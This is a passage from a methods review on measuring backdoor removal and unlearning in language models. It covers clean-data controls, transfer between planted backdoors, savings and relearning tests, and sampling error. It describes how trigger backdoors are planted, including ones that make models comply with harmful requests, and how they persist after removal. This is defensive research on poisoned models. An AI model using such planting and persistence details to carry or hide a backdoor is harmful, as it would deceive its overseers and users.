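The right target for removal is also the retain model's score, which is not always zero. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained on the data to be forgotten scored 98.25 on a measure of leakage in answers to direct questions. The retain model, which had never seen that data, scored 23.75, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. A method that lowered the score to 5 would have removed more than training on the data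 had added.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, asked three models which book by a fictional author shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the title it had learned, a retrained model made up a plausible one, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model wrote only "keen keen keen". They scored each answer by the log likelihood that the original model gave it, which was −0.007 for the learned title, −1.00 for the made-up title and −1.50 for the nonsense. Minimising this score would therefore favour the collapsed model over the retrained one.

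*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that on two versions of TOFU, models unlearned with earlier methods gave answers that shared much less wording with the right answers than a retrained model's did. Most of the unlearned models' answers made no sense. Without the retrained model for comparison, the low overlap would have looked like thorough forgetting.

Backdoor studies can use a model that never saw the poison in the same way. If the backdoor switches the output to German, this model's ASR should be close to zero. A clean model may sometimes write insecure code without any trigger, so the target for that backdoor is higher. The clean model sets the target for removal, and the clean-data control measures how close the poisoned model would get to it without the removal method. In the worked example, if a clean model has an ASR of 0%, the removal run covered 80% of the distance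 to that target and the control covered 29%. A study that compares a removal method only with a retrained model cannot show whether the method was necessary, even if the results match perfectly.

Some unlearning studies include a model trained only on the data to be kept. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) includes one alongside several methods for removing harmful answers and calls it a baseline for retention, a check on how well a model can keep its useful abilities. Testing the same model for harmful answers would make it close to a clean-data control, provided the training length and other settings matched.

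### How much plain fine-tuning forgets

Goel and colleagues turned this kind of fine-tuning into a baseline for forgetting called CF-k, after catastrophic forgetting. It trains the last k layers of a network further on the retained data and freezes the rest, in the hope that the trained layers lose the deleted data. A companion method, EU-k (for "exact unlearning"), resets the last k layers to random values and retrains them. Later studies adopted both methods. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024), for example, used them with k set to 5 and 10.

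In their main comparison, Goel and colleagues trained a classifier on five kinds of picture and then tried to make it forget one kind completely. They counted how many pictures of that kind it still recognised, both from its training set and among new ones.

| Method | Training pictures still recognised | New pictures still recognised | Error on all test pictures | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
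| Original network | 98.0% | 97.3% | 16.3% | 0 |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 4.4 |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 9.3% | 29.4% | 5.2 |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 31.9% | 9.4 |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 10.8 |
| Amnesiac | 22.3% | 21.6% | 74.3% | 1.7 |
| LCODEC | 20.7% | 20.2% | 80.3% | 226.9 |
| Full retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 12.3 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer on the remaining pictures (CF-1) reduced recognition of the deleted class from 98.0% to 18.3%. A new method that reached 10% in the same setting would show a drop of 88 points, but CF-1 alone produces a drop of about 80.

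Amnesiac and LCODEC, two published unlearning methods, seem to have destroyed the classifier rather than removed one kind of picture from it, although at first glance their results are close to CF-1's. A network that guesses at random among five kinds of picture would pick the deleted kind 20% of the time and be wrong on 80% of all test pictures. LCODEC's results are almost exactly that, and Amnesiac's are close. The retrained network's higher error comes from the deleted kind, not from damage. A fifth of the test pictures are of that kind, and a network that has never seen it gets all of them wrong.

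Goel and colleagues had to test two other methods on a different original network, and these did no better. After one of them, Fisher forgetting, the network recognised 94.6% of the deleted training pictures, up from 92.3%. Fisher forgetting also took 142 seconds, while full retraining took 10.

These figures probably overstate how quickly a backdoor would fade. When the data no longer contains a kind of picture, the score of its label drifts down, as the scores of missing tokens did in Han and colleagues' experiments. This would explain why training the last layer was enough. A backdoor that makes a classifier output "cat" would not fade this way, because clean data still contains cats.

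Goel and colleagues saw that deleting a whole class was too easy a test, so they designed a harder one. They swapped the labels of some cats and dogs, trained a network on the result, and then tried to make it forget the swapped examples. Both labels remain in the retained data, so suppressing one of them does not help. This time, resetting and retraining the last layer left much of the confusion in place. The retained data also affects this test, because training on its correctly labelled cats and dogs counteracts what the network learned from the swapped ones. Training on clean data usually does not counteract a rare trigger in this way.

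CF-k also differs from a clean-data control in ways that affect the size of the estimate. It freezes most of the network, so it may miss forgetting that would occur if every layer could change. CF-k ran for less time than EU-k because its layers did not start from random values. The gap between CF-10 and EU-10 in the table therefore combines the effects of resetting the layers and training for longer. Goel and colleagues present both methods as simple tools for analysis and do not expect either to be a gold standard.

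Training length also complicates measurement in language benchmarks. TOFU requires the computation for unlearning to grow in proportion to the number of examples to be forgotten. This makes sense for efficiency, but a method that makes a fixed number of passes through those examples takes ten times as many steps to forget 20 authors as to forget 2. Any natural forgetting would also have ten times as many steps in which to occur, so comparing the versions of the task would require a separate control for each.

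*FIT to Forget* (2026), which studies a series of deletion requests, compares all methods with the same retain model at each stage. To avoid training a retain model for every stage, it estimates the intermediate scores by linear interpolation between the scores of the initial fine-tuned model and the first retain model. An interpolation error affects all methods equally, so it changes the apparent size of their effects but not their ranking. Interpolation was reasonable in that study because the accuracy curves were smooth and almost always moved in one direction. It would be a poor substitute for running a backdoor control at each stage. In the table of average leads, the midpoint between leads of 6 and −2 has an ASR of 88%, while linear interpolation between the two endpoints gives 56%.

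### Backdoor removal as continual learning

Zhu and colleagues explicitly treat backdoor removal as a kind of forgetting. They describe the training of a poisoned classifier as a sequence of three tasks: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. They consider unlearning complete if the final network gives the same outputs as the clean network on both clean and triggered pictures. This is the retraining standard with the added requirement that nothing else changes.

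To work out what kind of training could achieve this, they use the simplified theory from Doan and colleagues, in which gradients stay fixed. If θ_c, θ_b and θ_u are the weights after the clean, backdoor and unlearning tasks, they conclude that

θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c)

Zhu and colleagues say it is necessary for the unlearning step to reverse the change that the backdoor made. This is a little too strong, because the outputs on triggered pictures would also return to normal if the step cancelled that change only in the directions that affect those pictures. The step should also be perpendicular to the gradients of the clean task, so that it doesn't affect ordinary accuracy.

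The theory implies that training on clean data does not affect a backdoor that is exactly perpendicular to the clean task. Natural forgetting is then zero, so the before-and-after drop equals the targeted effect even without a control. But Zhu and colleagues stress that many attacks are not perpendicular, and they designed their method partly for those. The short-lived image backdoors that Guo, Kumar and Tourani tested also suggest that natural forgetting in such networks can be considerable.

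Their method looks for small changes to a clean picture that make the poisoned network give the attacker's label while the picture still shows the same thing. It then trains the network to give the right label anyway. All the defences in the comparison could use 5% of the clean training data. Averaged over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the results included:

| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | ASR |
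|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 99.6% |
| I-BAU | 86.8% | 33.8% |
| ANP | 85.8% | 15.3% |
| SAU | 83.8% | 10.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 85.6% | 1.4% |

The new method clearly leaves the weakest backdoors, and it lowers accuracy by about 4 points. That loss rose to about 18 points against two attacks that Zhu and colleagues built specifically to defeat the method. But they did not include plain fine-tuning on the same clean pictures, so the 98-point drop in backdoor strength is only a before-and-after figure, and how much of it is a targeted effect remains unknown. That run would have been easy to add, since it needs only the clean pictures that every defence already had.

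The closest thing to a control is a test in which Zhu and colleagues removed their own additions and kept only standard adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered pictures. Standard adversarial training alone lowered the average ASR over four attacks from 99.5% to 5.3%, and the full method lowered it to 1.6%. The additions therefore account for 4% of the drop when it is measured in percentage points and about 13% when it is measured in log-odds. The additions made a much larger difference when Zhu and colleagues retrained the networks on a few poisoned pictures to bring the backdoor back. This raised the ASR to 66% after standard adversarial training, but only to 5.5% after the full method. An ASR near zero can therefore hide large differences between methods, as can an ASR near 100%.

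Zhu and colleagues also measured what was left of the backdoor inside the network. They used the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares the activity of units involved in the backdoor:

coefficient = average over layers of (S_treated − S_clean) ÷ (1 − S_clean)

S_treated is the similarity between the treated network and the poisoned one, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean network and the poisoned one. The coefficient is 0 for a network that is as similar to the poisoned one as a clean network is, and 1 for the poisoned network itself. Because the coefficient can be negative, Zhu and colleagues mapped it to a range from 0 to 1 with a formula that gives a clean network 0.12.

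They interpret lower values as more thorough removal, but this is doubtful below 0.12. Against one attack their method scored 0.014, so the treated network resembled the poisoned one even less than a clean network did. That may be the internal equivalent of forgetting too much. The coefficient can also be similar for methods that clearly differ. Over seven attacks, it averaged 0.108 for their method and 0.115 for SAU, but retraining on a few poisoned pictures brought the ASR back to about 10% after their method and 80% after SAU.

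## How is a clean-data control run and read?

Bouger and colleagues trained another copy of each model on clean text to check that removing one backdoor weakens others beyond what natural forgetting would explain. Their study shows how much such a control can establish and how easily readers can overinterpret it.

### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues used a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter model from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, six models in total. They gave each model eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three uncommon words.

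| Kind of backdoor | Behaviour after the trigger | Test for success |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German | Language-identification program |
| Sentiment | Describe something good, or something bad | Sentiment classifier |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Exact match |
| Letter case | Write only capitals, or only lower case | Check of the letters |

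In each of the 50 insertion steps, 1% of the batch, or about 10 of its 1,024 sequences, taught each backdoor, for a total of roughly 500 examples per backdoor. The Gaperon models already had their two language switches from pretraining, so they needed only the other six backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues then started eight separate 20-step removal runs from each backdoored model. In each run, 1% of the samples (about 200) contained one backdoor's trigger followed by the original English text. The control used text from the same collection of web pages without any triggers. They tested all eight triggers after every run and compared all eight removals with the same control.

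In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German switch also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French switch almost unchanged. Most of these effects were mutual, but the fixed sentences were an exception. Removing them weakened some of the other backdoors, while their own attack success rate stayed near 100% when other kinds of backdoor were removed.

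The control left the backdoors intact, so natural forgetting over those 20 steps was close to zero. Nearly all of the French switch's decline in the German removal run was therefore caused by the removal examples. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language switch also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. The model had learned the lower-case backdoor much later, so removing one backdoor can weaken another learned in a different training stage.

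### Measuring whether two removals change the same things

To explain why some removals spread and others do not, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes in the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and MLPs (blocks that process each position separately). For each component, they measured the cosine distance between its activity before and after removal training, at the last token of a prompt ending in a trigger. Averaging over many prompts gives one number per component, and the list of these numbers is the removal's shift profile.

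The cross activation shift distance (CASD) compares two such profiles. To see how close the removal of backdoor b′ comes to the removal of backdoor b, they used prompts with b's trigger and calculated

CASD = Σ | shift after removing b′ − shift after removing b |

where the sum covers all components. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French switch shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0. If removing the German switch shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same prompts, the CASD is 0.2. If removing "MY NAME IS BOB" shifts them by 0.1, 0 and 0, it is 0.6, so the German removal is the closer match.

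In the 8B Llama model, the runs that suppressed the French switch all ended with a CASD below 300. The ASR stayed high until the CASD had fallen far enough, then dropped sharply. Bouger and colleagues summarise the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put the cases in the same order. They report values of 0.875 to 0.945 for the four Qwen and Llama models, and 0.721 for the larger Gaperon.

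The paper describes the first four figures as means over the backdoors, but its detailed tables suggest that at least some are correlations over all the pooled points. For the small Llama model, the eight individual correlations run from −0.03 to 0.96 and average 0.66, well below the 0.875 in the summary. Leaving out two backdoors that the model had learned only weakly raises the average to 0.73.

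Even a high correlation is weak evidence for the proposed explanation. The points are successive steps of the same few runs, and every run starts with a high distance and a high ASR. The measurement also comes from the last token before the model's answer. A model that is about to write English instead of French must have different activity there, whatever caused the change, so a small CASD may partly be another way of observing a low ASR. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions can have a distance of zero. Bouger and colleagues accept that CASD is only a proxy. Reporting the control's own CASD would help, since their plots include only the removal runs.

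### How far this control reaches

The control's 20 steps come to about 84 million tokens, roughly 1/2,000 of the Chinchilla-optimal token count for an 8-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues saw a German switch slowly fade over a clean phase about 42 times as long, at 3.6 billion tokens or more. (This uses the batch size in *Pythia* (2023), 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.)

The learning rate was also low. Bouger and colleagues chose a rate typical of fine-tuning rather than pretraining, to limit catastrophic forgetting. Their learning rates over the 20 steps sum to at most 0.0006. The half-life of memorised items in *Octen-WebGR* corresponded to a sum of 0.42, about 700 times as much. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but much forgetting in this control would have been surprising.

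The flat control rules out natural forgetting as the explanation for the transfer in these 20 steps, but it is not evidence that the backdoors would survive a longer period of clean training.

The control also covers only one learning rate. In another experiment on the 8B Llama model, Bouger and colleagues varied the rate while removing either the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor, and the other backdoors weakened more at higher rates. Natural forgetting should also increase with the learning rate, and they don't report a separate control for each rate, so some of the extra weakening could be natural forgetting. This is probably the largest gap in the study, and one more clean run per rate would close it.

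In their experiment on the share of triggered samples, the original control is the right comparison for every share tested, because clean text is the case in which the share is zero. Transfer increased quickly as the share rose and then began to level off.

Evidence is more limited for the small models, which matter here because they may forget faster. The control values for the 1B models appear only in heatmaps, and Bouger and colleagues discuss the control alongside the 8B Llama result. The letter-case backdoors were also weak in the small Llama and Qwen models from the start. Bouger and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds for any model.

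### What the capability tests show

To check for general damage, Bouger and colleagues tested every version of every model on three standard benchmarks. They conclude that the versions stayed within 0.5 points of the original models, but their own tables contradict this. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Model | Original | With backdoors | Control | Range over the eight removals |
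|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.7–54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5–69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.3 (probably an error) | 36.4 | 33.9 | 34.3–36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1–62.7 |
| Gaperon-1B | 23.5 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 23.8–24.1 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5–49.9 |

The smaller Qwen model lost more than 6 points during the insertion stage, while the larger Gaperon gained almost 7. Bouger and colleagues attribute a drop shared by all versions to continued pretraining on this collection of text, but such a drop is hard to reconcile with the 0.5 points. The "original" row for the small Llama model repeats the smaller Qwen's scores exactly on all three benchmarks. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, and it makes it impossible to tell how much the Llama model lost.

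The control, rather than the original model, is the right comparison for judging the removal examples, because most of the change happened before removal began and the control went through it too. Bouger and colleagues say that the differences from the control were always below one point. Most were, but one removal in the 8B Llama model differed by 1.2 points on a science test, and several in the 1B Llama model differed by about 2 points on MMLU. In both cases, the removal model scored higher. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the transfer.

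The 1B Llama control is still odd. Twenty steps of training on clean text lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points, while most of the removal runs lowered it by less than one point. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap could be variation between training runs or a real effect of the trigger examples, and one run of each kind is not enough to tell which.

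Souly and colleagues re-ran the benchmarks on the original Pythia model instead of relying on its published scores, a precaution that would help any such study. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the original model's published score was 21.5%, but they measured 23.0%. The backdoored model scored 22.0%, so the backdoor seems to have improved the model by half a point compared with the published score, but lowered its score by one point compared with the original model in the same test set-up.

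### Matching the two runs

A control is only as good as its match with the removal run. Ideally, nothing differs except the removal examples.

| What to match | How | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Use the same saved copy | One backdoor may be stronger from the start |
| Documents | Use the same texts, without the removal examples' triggers | Less familiar text may cause more forgetting |
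| Order | Keep each text in the same batch | The last few batches affect the two models differently |
| Length | Use the same number of steps and tokens | The longer run has more time to forget |
| Learning-rate schedule | Copy the whole schedule, including any warm-up | Higher rates cause more forgetting |
| Optimiser state | Load the same saved state, or reset it in both runs | The first steps differ in size and direction |
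| Evaluation prompts | Use the same texts, triggers and decoding settings | Some prompts set off the backdoor more easily |

Matching the documents is easy with removal data like that of Bouger and colleagues. Each removal example is an ordinary web page with three extra words, so deleting those words from the finished dataset produces the control dataset. The two runs then differ by three words in about one document in a hundred. The words are best deleted after the texts have been assigned to batches, with each affected text continued for a few more tokens so that all the other text stays in place. It is unclear from Bouger and colleagues' description whether their control matched the removal runs this closely.

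Optimiser state matters most in short runs. When Adam starts with no history, its average gradient and the typical size it divides by both come from the same single gradient, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate on the first step, however small its gradient. A warm-up reduces the effect. A saved state instead carries over gradients from earlier training. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, these still make up about a third of the average after ten steps, halfway through a 20-step removal run. If the state comes from the end of the insertion stage, the first updates will continue to strengthen the backdoor. Souly and colleagues loaded Pythia's saved optimiser states and adjusted their hardware settings to keep the batch size the same.

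They also had to match learning rates when they compared poisoning at different points in pretraining. Pythia's schedule lowers the rate over time, so an early checkpoint would have trained on the poison at a higher rate than a late one. So they used the lowest rate for all three checkpoints. When they repeated the test with the original rates, the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

When a removal method changes the loss as well as the data, the control should keep every part of the loss except the one that targets the backdoor. If the method has several stages, the control needs the same number of steps in each.

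The control should use the same model and backdoor as the removal test, even though borrowing one from another model or backdoor would save computing. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for this in *Backdoor Collapse*. Their method plants two known backdoors in a poisoned model, makes the model's internal responses to them more alike, and then trains the model to answer normally when it sees the known triggers. As a control, they also fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean examples. The backdoors in this comparison had one-word, one-sentence or one-paragraph triggers, and the task was to judge film reviews.

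| Model | Trigger | ASR at start | After clean fine-tuning | After their method | Targeted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Word | 90.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1 point |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence | 96.6% | 22.8% | 9.2% | 14 points |
| Mistral-7B | Paragraph | 100% | 100% | 7.8% | 92 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Word | 98.0% | 86.0% | 8.3% | 78 points |

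The before-and-after drop is between 87 and 100 points in every row, but how much the method adds to clean fine-tuning varies widely. In Mistral, clean fine-tuning alone produced almost the same drop as the method for the one-word trigger, whereas the method accounted for nearly all of the drop for the paragraph trigger. The clean runs are only approximate controls, since the method has an extra stage of training. Even so, using the Mistral word result as the control for Qwen would have hidden a very large effect.

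Different triggers for the same behaviour can also fade at different rates. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Fine-tuning on refusals, without the trigger, cut the attack success rate from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a certain sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a Shakespearean style.

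### A trigger that nobody planted

The data that Bouger and colleagues use to remove a backdoor also shows the model about 200 texts in which three strange words appear and nothing unusual follows. All eight triggers are strange three-word phrases, so the model may have learned to ignore such phrases in general. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the transfer, but their clean-data control cannot test it because clean text contains no such phrases.

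A second control could measure the effect of practice at ignoring odd phrases. The researcher chooses three new words that have never been a trigger, such as "Saudade Fernweh Hiraeth", and puts them into the same places in the same documents, followed by the original English continuation. Everything else stays as it was in the removal run. There is no backdoor to undo, so any effect beyond the clean control's must come from that practice.

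Suppose, with invented numbers, that the French switch has an ASR of 97% after the clean control, 60% after training on the unplanted trigger and 5% after removal of the German switch. The total targeted effect of the German removal is then 92 points:

- 97 − 60 = 37 points come from seeing odd phrases followed by normal text
- 60 − 5 = 55 points come from removing an actual backdoor

If the second run also ended at 5%, there would be no sign that removing the German switch mattered. Both Bouger and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant a known backdoor and then remove it to weaken unknown ones. If an unplanted trigger worked just as well, the defender could skip the planting, which is the riskiest part.

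The existing results suggest it would not work as well. The trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" also consists of three uncommon words, and learning to ignore it barely affected the French switch. In a test by Iwahana and colleagues, the known backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the first barely weakened the second, although both triggers were odd strings inserted into the prompt. But the removal examples in that test contained only harmless requests, which might also explain why the second backdoor survived.

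In another experiment, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still noticeably weakened the French switch, so transfer does not require triggers of the same form. Removing the French switch had little effect on the emoji backdoor. These results do not measure how much of the transfer between, for instance, French and German comes from their similar triggers.

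A trigger can affect a model's behaviour even before it has been planted. Before Iwahana and colleagues planted their known backdoor, they tested its trigger, the word "BadMagic", on a Llama model that already had a backdoor triggered by a random string. The model complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those without any trigger. It had evidently generalised from one odd string to another. Rewriting the requests in the style of the Bible raised the figure to 86%, but part of that rise may have come from the rewriting obscuring the requests, since the test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance.

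Training such a model to ignore "BadMagic" would correct a response it already has, which is close to ordinary removal. So researchers need to test the new trigger on every behaviour in the study before training starts. If it sets off none of them, the second control measures the effect of odd phrases alone. If it sets off some of them, a strong effect in that run would mean the backdoors respond to a family of triggers.

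### Sampling error

An ASR is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If the true rate is p and the researcher tests n independent prompts, about 95% of estimates will fall within

± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p at 50% and 1,000 prompts, as in the tests by Bouger and colleagues, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. With p at 95%, it is 1.4 points. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 prompts for the harmful requests, so their margin is almost 10 points either way with p at 50%. The formula is unreliable when p is near 0% or 100%. If none of 1,000 prompts sets off the backdoor, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and if none of 99 does, it could be about 3%.

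The comparison between a removal run and its control can be more precise than either ASR, provided that both models get the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out the formula:

standard error = √( variance of the differences / n )

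For a backdoor, the difference on a prompt is 1 if only the control produces the behaviour, −1 if only the removal model does, and 0 if they agree. Suppose the ASR over 1,000 prompts is 60% after the control and 56% after removal, and that 70 prompts trigger the behaviour only in the control and 30 only in the removal model. The standard error of the difference is 1.0 points, and the 95% interval for the targeted effect runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points. If the researcher had tested the two models on different prompts, the interval would run from −0.3 to 8.3 points, which includes zero.

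All this assumes independent prompts. If a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 texts, the 1,000 results may contain little more information than 100. In the extreme case, where all ten answers to each text agree, the margin at 50% is 10 points instead of 3. A common remedy is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the data. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related answers instead of single ones. Treating related answers as independent may be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

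A transfer table with eight backdoors has 56 cells in which the removed backdoor and the tested one differ. With a 5% threshold for each cell, about three would look significant by chance even if no transfer existed. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which requires a p-value below 0.05/56 for the strongest result, 0.05/55 for the next, and so on. A drop from near 100% to near zero passes easily, so the correction matters mainly for moderate effects. It does not correct errors in the control. All the removals share one control run, so if that run happened to keep the French switch unusually strong, every effect on the French switch would look too large.

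A non-significant difference is not enough to show that a control left a backdoor intact, because a small enough test will never find a significant one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds, which the researcher fixes before the experiment. For example, a researcher might count a change of less than 3 percentage points as no change. Suppose the ASR then falls from 98.5% to 97.8% on 1,000 prompts, because the backdoor stops working on 12 prompts and starts working on 5 others. The 95% interval for the loss is about −0.1 to 1.5 points, which is entirely within the bounds, so the claim that the control left the backdoor intact holds for that run.

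### Variation between runs

Testing on more prompts gives a better estimate of what one trained model does, but not of what another run of the same training would have produced. Removal runs start from a finished model, so their starting weights are not random, but the choice and order of documents still vary between runs, and small rounding errors on the hardware can too.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models on standard tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.3 points on one task and 0.3 on another (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of teaching models to reason in Greek, found that accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points across three seeds of a single recipe, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. The same three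 models all reasoned in Greek every time. Because one behaviour can be stable across seeds while another in the same model is not, the variation of an ASR has to be measured on that ASR.

If the final ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the researcher does k runs of each kind, the standard error of the targeted effect is roughly

s × √(2/k)

With s at 4 points and one run of each kind, this is 5.7 points, so a targeted effect of 10 points could easily be chance. With five runs of each, it is 2.5 points. These figures leave out sampling error from the prompts and assume that the runs are independent. Giving each removal run and its control the same documents in the same order can reduce the noise further, because a batch that causes a lot of forgetting then affects both.

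The useful step that takes the least compute is to train the control twice with different seeds. The two results differ only by chance, so the gap between them gives a first idea of how large an effect has to be before it deserves attention. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* advises running this kind of check before testing any changes to the recipe.

Repeating only the removal stage doesn't show how results vary between poisoned models. The three backdoors that Souly and colleagues followed through clean training all began near 100% and faded at different rates. To support a claim about German switches in general, rather than about one copy of one model, researchers have to plant the backdoor again with each seed. Souly and colleagues repeated many of their poisoning experiments this way. They trained each of their 24 from-scratch configurations three times, for 72 models in all, and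 report the median of five runs in their main fine-tuning experiments.

The differences that Bouger and colleagues report for the French switch are so large that rerunning the experiments with different seeds is unlikely to reverse them. The intermediate cells of their tables, the learning-rate results and the 1B models most need repetition.

### Reading whole curves

A final ASR depends on when the researcher stopped training, since the two runs' ASR curves can cross and a backdoor that has disappeared can come back. Testing both runs at regular intervals avoids much of this problem. Bouger and colleagues plotted the ASR throughout their removal runs, and plotting the control on the same axes would show whether its ASR stayed flat.

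Tests should be closer together early on, when forgetting is usually fastest. A 20-step run can be tested after every step. In a longer run, testing at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on covers the early part without using much compute later. It also helps to record the average log probability of the backdoor's output alongside the ASR, because this reveals weakening while the ASR is still at 100%. Miller also recommends next-token probabilities because they reduce the noise from sampling answers.

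A researcher can also use the two curves to compare speeds. Suppose a removal run lowers the ASR to 10% after 20 steps, when the control is still at 97%. The researcher can keep running the control until it also reaches 10%. If that takes 4,000 steps, the removal examples removed the backdoor from the output 200 times as fast as clean text did. If it takes 30 steps, the removal examples saved ten steps.

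## Is a behaviour that has faded gone?

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero means only that a backdoor no longer appears in the tests. Training may have erased the behaviour or only suppressed it, and if it was only suppressed, a little further training could bring it back.

### Savings

In the relearning test that Ebbinghaus devised for human memory, he measured how much faster he could learn a list of nonsense syllables the second time. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula:

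savings = (L − L_t) ÷ L

L is the time it first took to learn the list, and L_t is the time it took to relearn it after a delay of t. If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn, savings are 0.25. Savings of zero mean that the first learning no longer helps.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied a related effect. A neural network learned a set of associations, then lost them while training on new ones. Retraining it on only some of the old associations also improved its performance on the rest. If the associations are unrelated, the retraining cannot have taught the network the ones it left out, so some trace of those must have survived in the weights.

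### The never-taught control

Ebbinghaus compared relearning with his own first attempt. That is a poor reference for a language model, because all the training since then may have changed how quickly it learns anything. A better one is a never-taught control, a model with the same training history except that it never learned the behaviour. Both models train on the same few examples of the behaviour, and the researcher counts the steps until each reaches a chosen ASR on other prompts:

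savings = 1 − (steps for the faded model ÷ steps for the never-taught model)

Without this control, fast relearning is weak evidence that a model retained the behaviour. Bouger and colleagues originally needed only 50 steps to teach their models the German switch, so a model that relearns it in 40 steps after it has faded may have retained very little of it.

Savings can also be negative, meaning that a model relearns a behaviour more slowly than a control that never learned it. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture, and compared them with generators that had never trained on it. After 50 updates, the unlearned generators produced fewer of the forgotten pictures than the control on MNIST (handwritten digits), but more on CelebA (celebrity faces). In the slower cases, unlearning may have trained the model to resist the behaviour, which the control was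 never trained to do, so slower relearning does not mean that the forgetting was more complete.

The retraining data also affects the result. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that retraining on the forgotten examples restored performance fastest, while unrelated data restored it more slowly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even harmless data tends to bring back unlearned content. Davidson and Mozer found that a network needs less retraining each time it returns to a task, so every test needs a fresh copy of the model.

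### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Relearning is an imperfect test because the retraining examples may teach the behaviour from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the forgotten material. They choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They make a model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four-fifths, and test it on the rest. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers on the untrained fifth must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

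Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test, all as multiple-choice questions. They tried three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten while lowering it on other text, another disrupts the model's internal activity on the forgotten topic, and the third trains on wrong answers. In the main comparison, Deeb and Roger considered only unlearned models whose accuracy on other material had dropped by no more than 5%. They measured

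recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one test, the second method was applied so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

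Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for the method that disrupts internal activity, but below 35% for the other two. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. So if the original model got nearly every birthday right, a recovery rate below 35% means the removal was close to complete, at least on this test.

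Guessing also inflates the recovery rate for the pretrained facts. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. The model would have recovered about 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 79%, which would still be most of the knowledge.

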